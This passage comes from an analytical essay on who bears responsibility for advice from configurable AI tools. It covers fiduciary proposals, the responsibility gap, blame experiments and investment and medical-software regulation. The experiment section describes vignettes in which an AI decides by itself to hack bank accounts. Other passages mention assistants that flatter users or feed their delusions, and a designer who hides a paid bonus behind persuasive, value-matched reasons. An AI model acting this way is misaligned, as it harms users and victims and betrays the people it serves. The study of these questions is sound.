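where "rest" is the weighted average of the dish's other scores. As w rises to 1, the quinoa's lead changes steadily from its present size to its lead on animals alone. Both are positive, so the quinoa must stay ahead throughout. If it falls behind, the program contains an error, as vegans and farmers could agree.

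AI models need more elaborate tests, because an instruction about values may have only a weak effect on their advice. A firm that promises advice to suit "your values" should check which users' values the advice suits. If it finds a gap between groups of users like the one in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, it should reduce the gap or at least tell the affected users.

The duty to filter out advice that harms others has a different basis, because the victim may never have used the tool. A man who plans to poison his aunt will not choose a setting that protects her, so the designer must set limits that do and be able to defend where they are set.

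### Can a setting be a way to avoid blame?

Martin's principle holds designers more responsible when users have no role, so a designer who wants to avoid blame can give users a nominal one.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person in such a role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, explains that the nearest human operator absorbs responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent.

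A setting can create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the lunch tool has an option to exclude farm records more than a year old. It is off by default and appears only on the fourth page of a menu. When Flora complains about the chicken, the firm replies that she could have turned it on. But no diner has a reason to prefer outdated records, so the option doesn't let people express different values. It only makes them responsible for the quality of the firm's data. Requiring Flora to tick a box accepting responsibility for her choices would be no better, because it would not give her any knowledge or control.

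A setting transfers responsibility to the user if it works and the user knows about it, understands what it does and can easily change it. A cancer threshold could meet these conditions if the screen showed a doctor how many missed cancers and false alarms to expect at each position. The designer can check for failure by looking at how people use the setting. If doctors with very different patients all leave the threshold at its default, the designer is probably still making the choice for them.

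Even a well-designed setting makes users responsible only for choosing among the options it offers. The designer is still responsible for offering those options, so a hospital that chose a reckless threshold would share the blame with a designer who had no good reason to allow it.

### Should AI developers be fiduciaries?

A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries, and doctors are too in many respects. Two papers from 2026 argue that the companies behind AI assistants should have similar duties.

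Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the idea of fiduciary obligation to assistants that people use over long periods. Developers keep control of how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. Users come to rely on it but cannot inspect its training or verify whose interests it serves. This power isn't enough to make the developer a fiduciary, since employers also have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange argues that a developer does this by designing an assistant that presents itself as being on the user's side, even if the developer denies it in the terms of service.

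A fiduciary has four duties in Lange's account: loyalty, care, candour and good faith. Under the duty of loyalty, the developer must not put its own interests above the user's. A trustee breaches this duty if she invests trust money in a business she profits from, even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgment free of that conflict of interest. A similar conflict arises if a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged. The developer must eliminate the conflict or, failing that, stop it from affecting the assistant, for example by separating the staff who design the assistant's behaviour from those who must meet engagement targets. If neither is possible, the developer must stop the activity.

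Care requires competent judgment and an effort to gather the information it depends on. Some harms become visible only over many conversations, as when an assistant gradually reinforces a user's delusions. In Lange's view, a developer who could detect such a pattern but doesn't look has failed in this duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. The maker of a lunch tool might have to compare a sample of the tool's farm records with recent inspections. Lange acknowledges that monitoring conversations also increases the developer's power over users, because the developer observes them more closely.

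Candour requires the developer to tell users what they need to know, both at the start and when something important changes. If the lunch tool switched from counting suffering per kilogram to counting it per animal, the developer should tell Flora beforehand. A warning at the start is not enough for a lasting tendency such as flattery. Lange points out that people forget the warning or assume the current conversation is an exception, so the assistant also has to be candid during the conversation.

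Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may use its power. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant push back against users more often because the company believes this is good for them. The company expects engagement to fall, so it isn't acting out of self-interest, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. But the update overrides instructions that some users had given their assistants. Lange thinks these users have a legitimate complaint even if the company is right about what is good for them, because they never authorised it to decide. A company may still make changes that the law requires or that protect other people, if that is its real reason.

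Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, derives similar duties from the human-like way chatbots present themselves. An agent that talks like an adviser invites the trust people give advisers. A platform that has taken money from payday lenders should disclose this when a user asks about small-business loans, and the agent may refuse to answer if a conflict is serious enough. Erickson argues that these duties can fall on the companies that design and deploy a chatbot, even if critics object that the chatbot itself is a tool, like a hammer, and has no duties.

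Flora's tool might not give rise to fiduciary duties, because a diner who uses it once has barely entered a relationship with its maker. Lange holds that the strength of the developer's undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much it invites users to disclose, and how long the developer means them to use it. A general assistant that Flora had configured with her own instructions and used for months would meet the standard, but a model she downloaded and ran herself might not. Fiduciary duties therefore add to the designer's ordinary duties but can't replace them, since even the maker of a tool that people use once must be honest about it.

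The objection from user autonomy is that acting in a person's best interests can mean overriding her wishes. A company required to act in Flora's best interests might decide that she needed more protein and rank the salmon above the quinoa. Erickson discusses a user who asks which vape is best. An agent that considered only his health would refuse to answer, but Erickson thinks an agent could warn him and still give the information, and refuse only egregious requests, such as those for help with a crime. In cases in between, the response would depend on factors such as how severe the harm is and whether it affects other people.

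Lange's duty of good faith gives a firmer answer, because it allows the company to change the assistant for the user's benefit only if she authorises it. For a tool that people configure, loyalty is therefore best understood as loyalty to the values they entered. The company could tell Flora that her lunch was low in protein, but it could not secretly change the ranking.

Other critics doubt that the approach would work in practice. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to treating online platforms as fiduciaries. Lange summarises their objections as a structural conflict of interest, the difficulty of enforcing such duties at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label would displace stronger measures. He responds by limiting his proposal to long-term use of assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. This addresses the last objection better than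 the first. Lange says that it is hard, with current methods, to separate engagement from the goals a commercial assistant is trained to pursue, so the duty of loyalty may be hardest to fulfil in commercial assistants, where users most need it.

### People who never used the tool

A fiduciary's loyalty is to the user, which does little to protect other people, such as an aunt the user wants to poison. Gabriel and colleagues account for such people in a model whose four parties are the assistant, the user, the developer and society. In their view, an assistant should be loyal to its user, but it fails if it disproportionately favours any party at another's expense. They list six ways this can happen.

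A lunch tool would favour its developer over its user if it promoted dishes for money. It would favour the user over society if it helped the user harm other people. If it hid every meat dish to meet a national climate target, it would favour society over the user. It could also favour the assistant over the user, by steering Flora towards tastes that were easier for it to satisfy. In the remaining two failures, the tool harms society to benefit the developer or the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues also include harm that benefits nobody, such as an allergic reaction caused by a software fault.

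This model improves on the fiduciary proposals by including people who never chose to use the tool. It also shows that a designer can wrong users by restricting them too much. But it doesn't specify when favouring one party becomes disproportionate. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that societies should agree on principles through fair deliberation. *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk by Gabriel (2025) on the same problem, argues that telling an AI system to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives inadequate guidance when several parties are involved. Until societies agree on better principles, each company has to set its own limits and answer for them.

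### Many hands and the responsibility gap

So far the designer has been one person or firm, but most tools have several makers. Suppose Flora asks for advice through a restaurant chain's app. An AI company trained the model, the chain wrote the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, another firm supplied the farm records, and Flora typed the request. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how this creates a problem of many hands for AI agents. The standing instructions, the user's request, the model's output and the other software the model uses can all affect the result, and nobody fully controls it.

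It is also harder to assign responsibility for machines that learn. People usually hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does if it works as specified, and sometimes turn to the manufacturer if it doesn't. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls the principle behind this the instrumental theory. For example, a driver is responsible if a properly working car hits someone, but has an excuse if the brakes fail without warning. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this approach fails when neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what a learning machine will do. He concluded that society must then either do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the outcome.

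*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think the gap cannot be closed, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with the uncertainty. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* is closer to the deflationists. It argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. According to *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, if someone releases an agent for which no human can fairly be responsible, that will itself result from human decisions.

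This last argument is convincing for advisory tools. An AI company can't predict what its model will tell Flora, but it knows that models sometimes invent facts, and it can measure how often. The company accepts this risk by offering the model as a source of advice about food, and it should be able to explain why the risk is reasonable.

If the company tested the model thoroughly and warned users about its weaknesses, a rare error might still be nobody's fault. But the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish a gap in blame from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. Even if nobody is to blame for the error, the company can explain it to Flora and try to stop it from happening again.

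The restaurant chain in this example is a deployer. Lange argues that a developer's duties belong to whoever has the relevant control, so if the chain's instructions set the default, the chain has to justify it. A deployer often knows its users better than the model's maker does; for example, a hospital knows which patients it treats. But a deployer usually can't inspect the model, so it depends on the maker to be honest about the model's faults. A maker that hid a fault would be responsible for the deployer's resulting mistakes as well as its own.

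Customers seldom know who built which part of a tool. The Blog of the APA (2025), published by the American Philosophical Association, argues that a business remains responsible for work it has outsourced. It cites Air Canada, which was liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, and SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords and paid a significant settlement. Neither deploying a tool, as Air Canada did, nor supplying one to other businesses, as SafeRent did, guarantees protection from legal claims.

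### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Under Grodzinsky and colleagues' second rule, responsibility for a computing artefact is "not a zero-sum game", and nobody's responsibility shrinks simply because more people become involved. Assigning more responsibility to the restaurant chain therefore does not reduce anyone else's.

Suppose the quinoa has run out and Flora's weights give the salmon 3.9 and the chicken 3.7. The data supplier carelessly adds 0.5 to the chicken's total, and the chain secretly adds another 0.5 because it makes more profit on chicken. Either addition alone would have put the chicken ahead, at 4.2. The supplier was just as careless as it would have been without the chain's bonus, and its error was just as capable of changing Flora's lunch. So the chain's cheating does not halve the supplier's responsibility, though it would if responsibility were a fixed amount that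 the two shared.

The case is harder if each party adds only 0.15. Either addition alone would raise the chicken only to 3.85, but together they raise it to 4.0. Some philosophers think each party is then less responsible for the outcome, because each supplied only part of what was needed to bring it about. Others disagree, since every cause depends on other conditions. Even on the first view, the supplier's share is smaller because its own error contributed only 0.15. It would be equally small if a random computer fault had added the other 0.15, although nobody would then be responsible for the rest.

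Unlike blame, compensation is normally a fixed amount. If Flora were owed $20, the payments would normally have to add up to $20, however many people were at fault. People may think of blame as fixed too because they confuse it with compensation.

### One bad lunch, five causes

Suppose again that the quinoa has run out. The tool recommends the chicken over the salmon, and Flora orders it. She later learns that the chicken came from a cruel farm. One firm designed the tool and runs it. Each row of the table gives a different reason for the recommendation. The tool applies Flora's usual weights in every row except the first two.

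| Cause | Chicken | Salmon | Flora's responsibility | The designer's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her weights: she knowingly puts 0.5 on cost and 0.2 on animals | 5.5 | 3.3 | High: she chose the priorities | Low: the tool applied them correctly |
| The default: a hidden setting puts 0.8 on cost | 6.3 | 2.5 | Low: she didn't know there was a choice | High: it chose the default and hid it |
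| The measure: the tool counts suffering per animal without saying so | 5.7 | 3.9 | Low: she couldn't tell what the score meant | High: it chose the measure and didn't disclose it |
| Bad data: an old record lists the farm as free-range | 6.7 | 3.9 | Low: she had no reason to doubt the record | High if it could have checked, low if the farm deceived it |
| A commercial tie: the farm pays for a secret bonus of 0.5 | 4.2 | 3.9 | None for the bonus | Very high: it knowingly misled her |

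Flora is mainly responsible only when her own priorities rank the chicken first. Even then, the designer would be more responsible if the tool had described the farm misleadingly. In the other rows, Flora's responsibility would grow with what she knew. For example, if she had read the words "sponsored dish", she would share responsibility for ordering the chicken.

The hidden default and the undisclosed measure are similar, but they call for different remedies. The designer can easily make a default visible and adjustable. Most diners have never thought about how to count animals, so the designer may have to choose a measure for them. Either measure could be a responsible choice if the designer had reasons for it and told diners which one was used.

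If the data are outdated, the designer's blame is for negligence and depends on how easily it could have found the error. If the farm forged its inspection report, the farm deserves most of the blame, though the designer might still have to explain why it relied on farms to report on themselves.

The commercial tie is worse because the designer acted deliberately and benefited from Flora's ignorance. It would also wrong diners whose lunch it didn't change. The thrifty diner's weights favour the chicken anyway, but he too believed the ranking reflected only his values. Like the beneficiary of the self-dealing trustee, he was entitled to advice free of the adviser's conflict of interest.

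A restaurant chain that deployed the tool would take over much of the designer's responsibility for any default or bonus the chain set. The designer would still have to explain why its software let a deployer hide a bonus from diners.

These cases support the general rule that people are responsible for a choice if they controlled it and could reasonably have foreseen its effects. This includes choices about what others could know and control. A designer can therefore pass a choice to users only by also giving them the knowledge and control they need to make it.

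The rule does not settle how much checking is reasonable. Visiting every farm each week would catch more cruelty but might make the tool too expensive to offer, and the diners who lost it would go back to guessing. If a company can detect but not remove a bias it never chose, such as one a model acquired in training, it should disclose the bias. Whether it should also withdraw the model is unclear and depends on how much good the advice does otherwise.

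Sometimes it isn't clear whether the advice was wrong. Suppose the tool had told Flora that it counted suffering per animal, and she had accepted this without much thought. After reading about the farm, she decides that suffering per kilogram matters more. The designer was open about the measure and the tool applied it correctly, but the recommendation no longer fits what she means by caring about animals. We can't tell from the rule whether the tool got her values wrong or she has since changed them.

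## How do people share out blame for advice in experiments?

Flora's friends might not divide the blame for her lunch as a philosopher would recommend. Researchers have studied how people divide blame by asking them to rate the parties in a story or by letting them pay to punish someone. The results show what people think and do, which may or may not be fair.

### Does bad advice excuse the person who follows it?

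The study closest to ordinary advice is *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), an experiment with real money. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice to be selfish or advice to give, written by a person or by GPT-4, while others got no advice.

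A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. Each judge had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a chooser, who lost three points for every point spent. The judges knew what the advice recommended and whether an AI had written it, but they did not read it. The table shows the average number of points they spent on punishing someone who chose selfishly.

| Advice the selfish person had received | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
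|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Give to the charity | 6.21 | 6.03 |

With no advice, the figure was 5.41. Selfish advice therefore partly excused people, reducing their punishment by about a fifth regardless of who had written it. Ignoring advice to give made the punishment harsher. That fits the Bucharest philosophers' claim that an adviser can increase its user's responsibility. But the judges also seem to have disliked people ignoring advice of any kind. Among people who gave to the charity, they punished those who had rejected a human adviser's selfish advice slightly more (2.24 points) than those who had received no advice (1.92).

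After each decision, the judges rated responsibility on a scale from 0 (the chooser was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible). When the chooser had followed advice to give, the average rating was 37.5 for a human adviser and 35.0 for an AI. When the chooser had followed selfish advice, the averages were 37.8 and 35.7. The judges held the chooser mainly responsible in each case, but assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI.

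The difference between human and AI advisers is too small to conclude much from. When a chooser ignored a person's advice to give and acted selfishly, the judges still rated the adviser at 16, although it is hard to see what the adviser had done wrong. Some judges may have been avoiding the end of the scale. Leib and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory and offer several reasons why the difference did not carry over to punishment. The judges may have been unwilling to pay to punish, or the difference may have been too small to affect how much they spent. The scale also made them think about both parties, whereas they could punish only the chooser.

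Another drawback of the scale is that it treats responsibility as a fixed amount. A judge who thought the chooser and the adviser were both fully responsible could only mark 50, as would one who thought each was half responsible.

### When the AI chooses the harmful means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, avoided this problem by asking participants to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. In their first study, 50 people read about a man, Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly." The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45.

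Later studies, with about 160 people each, varied who chose the aim, who chose the means and who carried out the hacking. The table gives the average blame ratings from three of these studies.

| What happened | Person | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack a bank, and it does | 87 | 47 | not in the story |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | not in the story |
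| Brown mentions his political plans, and the AI decides to seek money and to hack | 49 | 73 | not in the story |
| The AI tells Brown to hack a bank, and he does | 87 | 57 | not in the story |
| The AI tells Brown to make money, and he decides to hack | 94 | 26 | not in the story |
| Brown orders the hack, and the developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI decides to hack, and the developer had not tested it properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

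Brown gets the most blame whenever he knowingly chooses or carries out the crime. When the AI picks the criminal means, he gets much less, but never close to zero. He still gets 49 in the third row, which is surprising because he only told the AI that he wanted to fund a political campaign. Participants may have suspected him of wanting the money by any means, or they may have been reluctant to clear the only human in the story.

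The fourth and fifth rows are the most relevant to advice, because there the AI only gives instructions and a person acts on them. Brown received a blame rating of 87 whether he gave the order to commit the crime or obeyed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an instruction and an AI as much less so. People also blamed a human (50) more than an AI (26) for making the same vague request for money when the other party responded by hacking.

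Participants blamed the developer heavily both when it had not looked for the danger and when it had found the danger and released the system anyway. The difference between 78 and 82 was not statistically significant. Lange's duty of care likewise covers a failure to look for danger.

An earlier study, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), asked about forward-looking responsibility as well as blame and found a different order. People assigned the strongest duties to the AI's user (4.93 on average), then to its developer (4.33), and the weakest to the AI itself (3.27). Those who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their judgments blamed the AI less. The ranking of users and developers thus depends on the story and on which kind of responsibility researchers ask about.

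### Does adding a party reduce everyone else's blame?

When the AI decided to hack, Brown's blame rating was 50 in the story without a developer and 36 in the story with one, even though Brown behaves worse in the second story, where he leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes shopping. The AI's rating did not change significantly. The comparison is weak because the two groups were recruited separately and the drop in Brown's rating is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044).

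Participants may have had a good reason to blame Brown less, although this would seem to be a mistake under Grodzinsky and colleagues' rule that responsibility is not a zero-sum game. In the story, experts say that proper testing could have revealed the problem, which suggests that an ordinary user had little chance of predicting it. Participants' ratings of how far Brown could have foreseen the harm fell from 42 to 25, so they may have blamed him less because they thought he knew less.

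The result of another of Carro and Lagnado's studies is harder to defend in this way, because describing an AI as two components shouldn't make its user less responsible. The components were a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown did the same thing as before and there was no careless developer, but his blame fell to 28, while the language model got 70 and the tool 79.

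Participants' blame ratings didn't add up to a fixed total either. The ratings for Brown and the AI add up to 123, and those for Brown, the AI and the developer add up to 187. People seem to assign more blame in total when they hear of another wrongdoer, but less to the user.

### Where does the AI's share go?

Many of these participants blamed the AI itself, which courts cannot do. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people reassign that blame when they have to. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that made and ran the AI, and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided all the fault again among the other three.

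About 36% of the jurors assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors did this more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm than in the two where it had not, so some of the fault assigned to the AI may have been blame for what the company built. Jurors who blamed the AI were at most slightly more likely to think that AI systems can plan or feel, which also suggests that people can blame a machine without regarding it as a moral agent.

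Three jurors gave identical first answers in a case about a leaked novel, but changed them in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B kept the three human parties in the same proportions, since 40 is 47% of the remaining 85. Juror C multiplied the victim's share by two and a half and reduced the company's share.

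If the company ought to absorb the AI's entire share, both B and C moved blame to the wrong people. By that standard, blame moved wrongly to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If jurors should just keep the proportions among the other parties the same, only answers like C's count, and the figure is 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is the better measure of a change of mind, because B never came to think worse of the victim relative to the company. The higher figure depends on a view about what companies owe. Even the 27% may include some answers that would have changed anyway, because no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still included.

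In one of the cases, a man with obesity asks a friend for a weight-loss plan. The friend gets a diet from an AI, with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. He passes on the diet and the warning, and adds his own suggestion of a weekly 24-hour fast. The man knows he has a kidney condition but follows the diet and the fast without seeing a doctor, and the fasting puts him in hospital. With the AI removed, jurors gave the man 64% of the fault on average, and the friend and the company together got the other 36%. That 36% is close to the responsibility that judges assigned to advisers in Leib and colleagues' study, although the two studies asked different questions. The jurors also knew that the AI's diet was safe, so the case does not show that a warning protects a company whose advice causes the harm.

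In the leaked novel case, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished book to an AI system to get comments on it. The company trains its AI on uploads by default, the editor has not opted out, and the AI later reproduces long passages for strangers. The jurors' average answers were close to the split the researchers had designed the case to produce, with about 45% each for the company and the editor and 10% for the author. But the jurors had also read that the editor could have opted out and knew he should ask before uploading, and that the company could have asked for explicit consent. If the setting had been well hidden and the editor had had no duty to ask, they might have answered very differently.

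### Which adviser would people rather ask?

A person's choice of adviser affects her responsibility too, so it matters what attracts people to one. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, the advisers would reply roughly as follows:

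- **Shared decision and reasons:** Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- **Shared decision only:** Go to the party, because it will strengthen your reputation.
- **Shared reasons only:** Stay at home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself.

Participants said they would rather ask the adviser that shared only their reasons in 40% of cases, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision in 31%, and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear an alternative if it appeals to something they care about. However, the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may have picked the supposedly contrary adviser because they agreed with it.

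The preference did not last when participants chose an adviser for new tasks without seeing its replies. Their choices shifted towards the adviser that shared both decision and reasons, and none of the three advisers was clearly preferred. Participants declined AI help in 12% of choices when the AI would only advise, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them. The advising and acting questions used the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% is not due to harder tasks. People apparently care about keeping the final decision.

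All these choices were hypothetical, and the study did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice. Still, its main result suggests a way to mislead users. A designer could build a secret bonus for chicken into a tool and have it tell Flora that buying from this farm will encourage the farm to treat its birds better. She might find that more appealing than a correct recommendation with reasons she doesn't share. The designer would then have used the values she entered to hide its own interest, and her liking the explanation would not be evidence that she had judged it well.

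### What can these judgments show about a fair division?

None of these experiments varies who set the tool's values, which is the most important comparison for a configurable tool, and a limited search found no other study that makes it. Carro and Lagnado come closest by varying who chose the aim, but ordering a bank robbery differs from setting a weight in more than one way. For example, the user who orders the robbery intends harm, which isn't true of a diner who puts half of the weight on cost to get a cheap lunch.

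A better test would keep the meal and the bad recommendation the same. It would change only who had put most of the weight on cost (Flora, the designer through a default, or the restaurant) and whether Flora could see that setting. Without the second change, researchers could not tell whether people blamed her for choosing the weights or for ignoring them.

Even a perfect experiment would not settle who deserves the blame, because most people might agree on an unfair division, as they seem to when they blame Brown less because the AI has two parts. Their judgments are better evidence when they follow a principle that survives criticism. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. Where two parties had both caused harm unintentionally but differed in duty or ability,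 the party with more duty or ability was assigned at least as large a share of fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. This agrees with the view that blame depends on control and duty. The study is weaker evidence about exact percentages, because parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

Jurors may also adjust their findings to get the result they want. In the last part of the study, some jurors learned of legal rules under which one percentage point could decide who had to pay. Few answers crossed such a threshold (10 of 258, compared with 3 of 131 from jurors who had not learned of the rules). But one juror cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, with almost the same explanation as before, when 50% would have left the victim with no compensation.

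The samples limit the conclusions further. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, and most judged short invented stories. The mock jurors all had university degrees and, unlike a real jury, never discussed a case with one another.

The findings are more useful for predicting blame than for justifying it. If some people shift an AI's share of the fault onto the victim, a company can foresee that people may blame its customers for its mistakes. It then has a reason to record what the user chose, what the default was and what the tool displayed, so that whoever judges the case does not have to guess.

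## How does the law divide liability between makers and users?

Financial regulators dealt with advice based on a client's values long before AI models gave any. An investment adviser is supposed to recommend what suits the client's aims, so regulators had to decide who is responsible for the result if the adviser misunderstands those aims or the client misstates them. The rules for medical software and for AI in general are newer and leave more questions open.

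### Asking investors what they want

In the United States, investment advisers are fiduciaries by law. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, states in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) that they must "adopt the principal's goals, objectives, or ends". Robo-advisers have the same duty. An adviser must make reasonable enquiries about an ordinary client's finances, experience and goals. It must also eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. This duty of loyalty is weaker than the one Lange proposes for AI developers, because the client can agree to a conflict.

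A robo-adviser may base its advice solely on a client's answers to a questionnaire. In 2017 guidance reproduced in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), SEC staff observed that some firms recommended a portfolio based only on age, income and financial goals, and that often nobody was available to ask a follow-up question. The staff suggest that firms explain unclear questions in pop-up boxes and flag contradictory answers. They also suggest telling clients about the algorithm's assumptions and whether an outside developer earns fees from the products the algorithm recommends.

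The European Union has more detailed rules. MiFID II, its main law on investment services, requires advisers to assess whether a product is suitable for the client. Since 2 August 2022, they have also had to meet the client's sustainability preferences, as Elvinger Hoss' *MiFID ESG suitability requirements specified by ESMA* explains. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes how firms should ask about these preferences.

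Suppose Flora has €10,000 to invest and wants to avoid factory farming. The firm first asks whether she has any sustainability preferences. If she does, she can ask for a minimum share of investments that meet either of two legal definitions of "sustainable", or for products that take account of particular harms, such as emissions or water use. The firm can also ask whether she wants to exclude some industries. It must take a "neutral and unbiased approach" to avoid influencing her answers, and even the fonts and line spacing should not push her towards a particular answer.

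This requires the firm to be neutral in how it collects Flora's values, but the rules for applying those values are not neutral in content. Under the guidelines, a firm first finds the products that suit her finances, experience and other investment aims, including her tolerance for risk, and only then looks among them for one that meets her sustainability preferences. It would reject a fund that was excellent for animals but too risky for her at the first step, however much weight she wanted to put on animals. If the firm used a weighted sum instead, it could recommend that fund. Regulators have good reasons to protect people's savings in this way, but they have decided for every client that no amount of sustainability can make up for an unsuitable risk.

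If no suitable product meets a client's sustainability preferences, the firm may recommend another product only after she has adapted her preferences, and it must record her decision. The firm should not tell her what sustainable products it sells until she has said she wants to adapt her preferences, which makes it harder to talk her into preferring whatever it has in stock. A client who gives no answer counts as "sustainability-neutral", so the firm may recommend products with or without sustainable features. In practice, the firm's other criteria then determine what it recommends, so the default is less impartial than the label suggests.

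The guidelines cover the choice between averages and worst cases. If a couple invest together and can't agree whose knowledge, finances or aims the firm should go by, the firm should use the lesser knowledge, the weaker finances and the more cautious aims, or decline to advise them. Averaging the couple's knowledge would probably break the rules.

These duties remained in place after an attempt to reform them in 2026. On 12 November the European Parliament approved simpler information documents for financial products but rejected another law from the same package by 15 votes, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement by the Parliament's Renew Europe group. The rejected law would have required people who promote investments on social media to disclose their deals with the products' makers.

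### Who pays when the answers are wrong?

If the questionnaire is poor, the firm is responsible. ESMA's guidelines tell firms not to give clients the impression that the client decides whether a product is suitable, and not to make clients confirm that it is. Neither a disclaimer nor an agreement signed by the client reduces the firm's responsibility. Similarly, the SEC sees few circumstances, if any, in which an adviser could lawfully use a clause limiting its liability to make an ordinary client give up claims that the law does not allow her to waive.

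The two systems differ slightly in how they treat wrong answers from a client. The SEC's view is that an adviser that has made reasonable enquiries can generally rely on what a client says about her finances, and is not at fault if she misled it. ESMA also expects clients to give correct information, but it wants firms to take reasonable steps to check it. A firm should ask Flora how much she would be willing to lose over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. If she describes herself as adventurous but could not bear to lose 5% of her savings, the firm has to notice the contradiction and resolve it with her.

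Both approaches divide liability according to what each party could know. Flora knows more about her income, and the firm knows more about how people misread questions about risk. The firm must also do things that no client could do for herself: test its algorithm, keep records of changes to it and, where necessary, stop giving advice if it finds an error that would probably make the advice unsuitable.

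Some robo-advisers let clients pick a portfolio other than the one recommended. The SEC staff suggest that the firm consider explaining why it thinks the recommended one fits better, perhaps using a pop-up box to point out that the client's choice conflicts with her stated aims. A client who reads such a warning and goes ahead has made an informed choice and would find it hard to blame the firm for the result.

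A client cannot always recover her losses when a firm breaches its duty. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients cannot sue for damages under the federal law that makes advisers fiduciaries. They can sue to cancel the contract and recover what they paid for the advice, and they may have other claims under state law. Otherwise they depend on the SEC to act. If the advice was suitable when the firm gave it, the client bears the loss when the market falls.

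One SEC case resembles the example in which a secret bonus made Flora's tool recommend the chicken. In 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges about a robo-adviser, without admitting or denying them. According to the SEC, Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much of each portfolio to hold in cash, but it actually based the amounts on how much it wanted to earn from the cash. The SEC also said Schwab's own data showed that the cash would reduce clients' returns under most market conditions. Clients could have answered every question honestly and still received advice shaped by Schwab's interests.

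### Can the clinician check the recommendation?

US regulation of clinical decision support depends on how the software and the clinician divide the work. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA's rules for medical devices cover "device" software but not "non-device" software. To count as non-device, software must meet four conditions in the 2016 law. One excludes any program that analyses a medical image, so the heart scan program is a device regardless of how many settings its designer offers.

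Another condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. Under the previous policy, exempt software had to offer a list of options. Hooper Lundy explains that the agency will no longer enforce its device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other conditions.

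A single recommendation can be as easy to check as a list if the software shows its reasons, but checking takes time. Under the FDA's guidance, software for time-critical decisions fails the test of independent review. This fits the moral principle that a person is responsible for missing an error only if she had a fair chance to find it. But Covington notes that the FDA has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. A warning that a patient may have a dangerous infection might leave a doctor five minutes to respond, or an hour.

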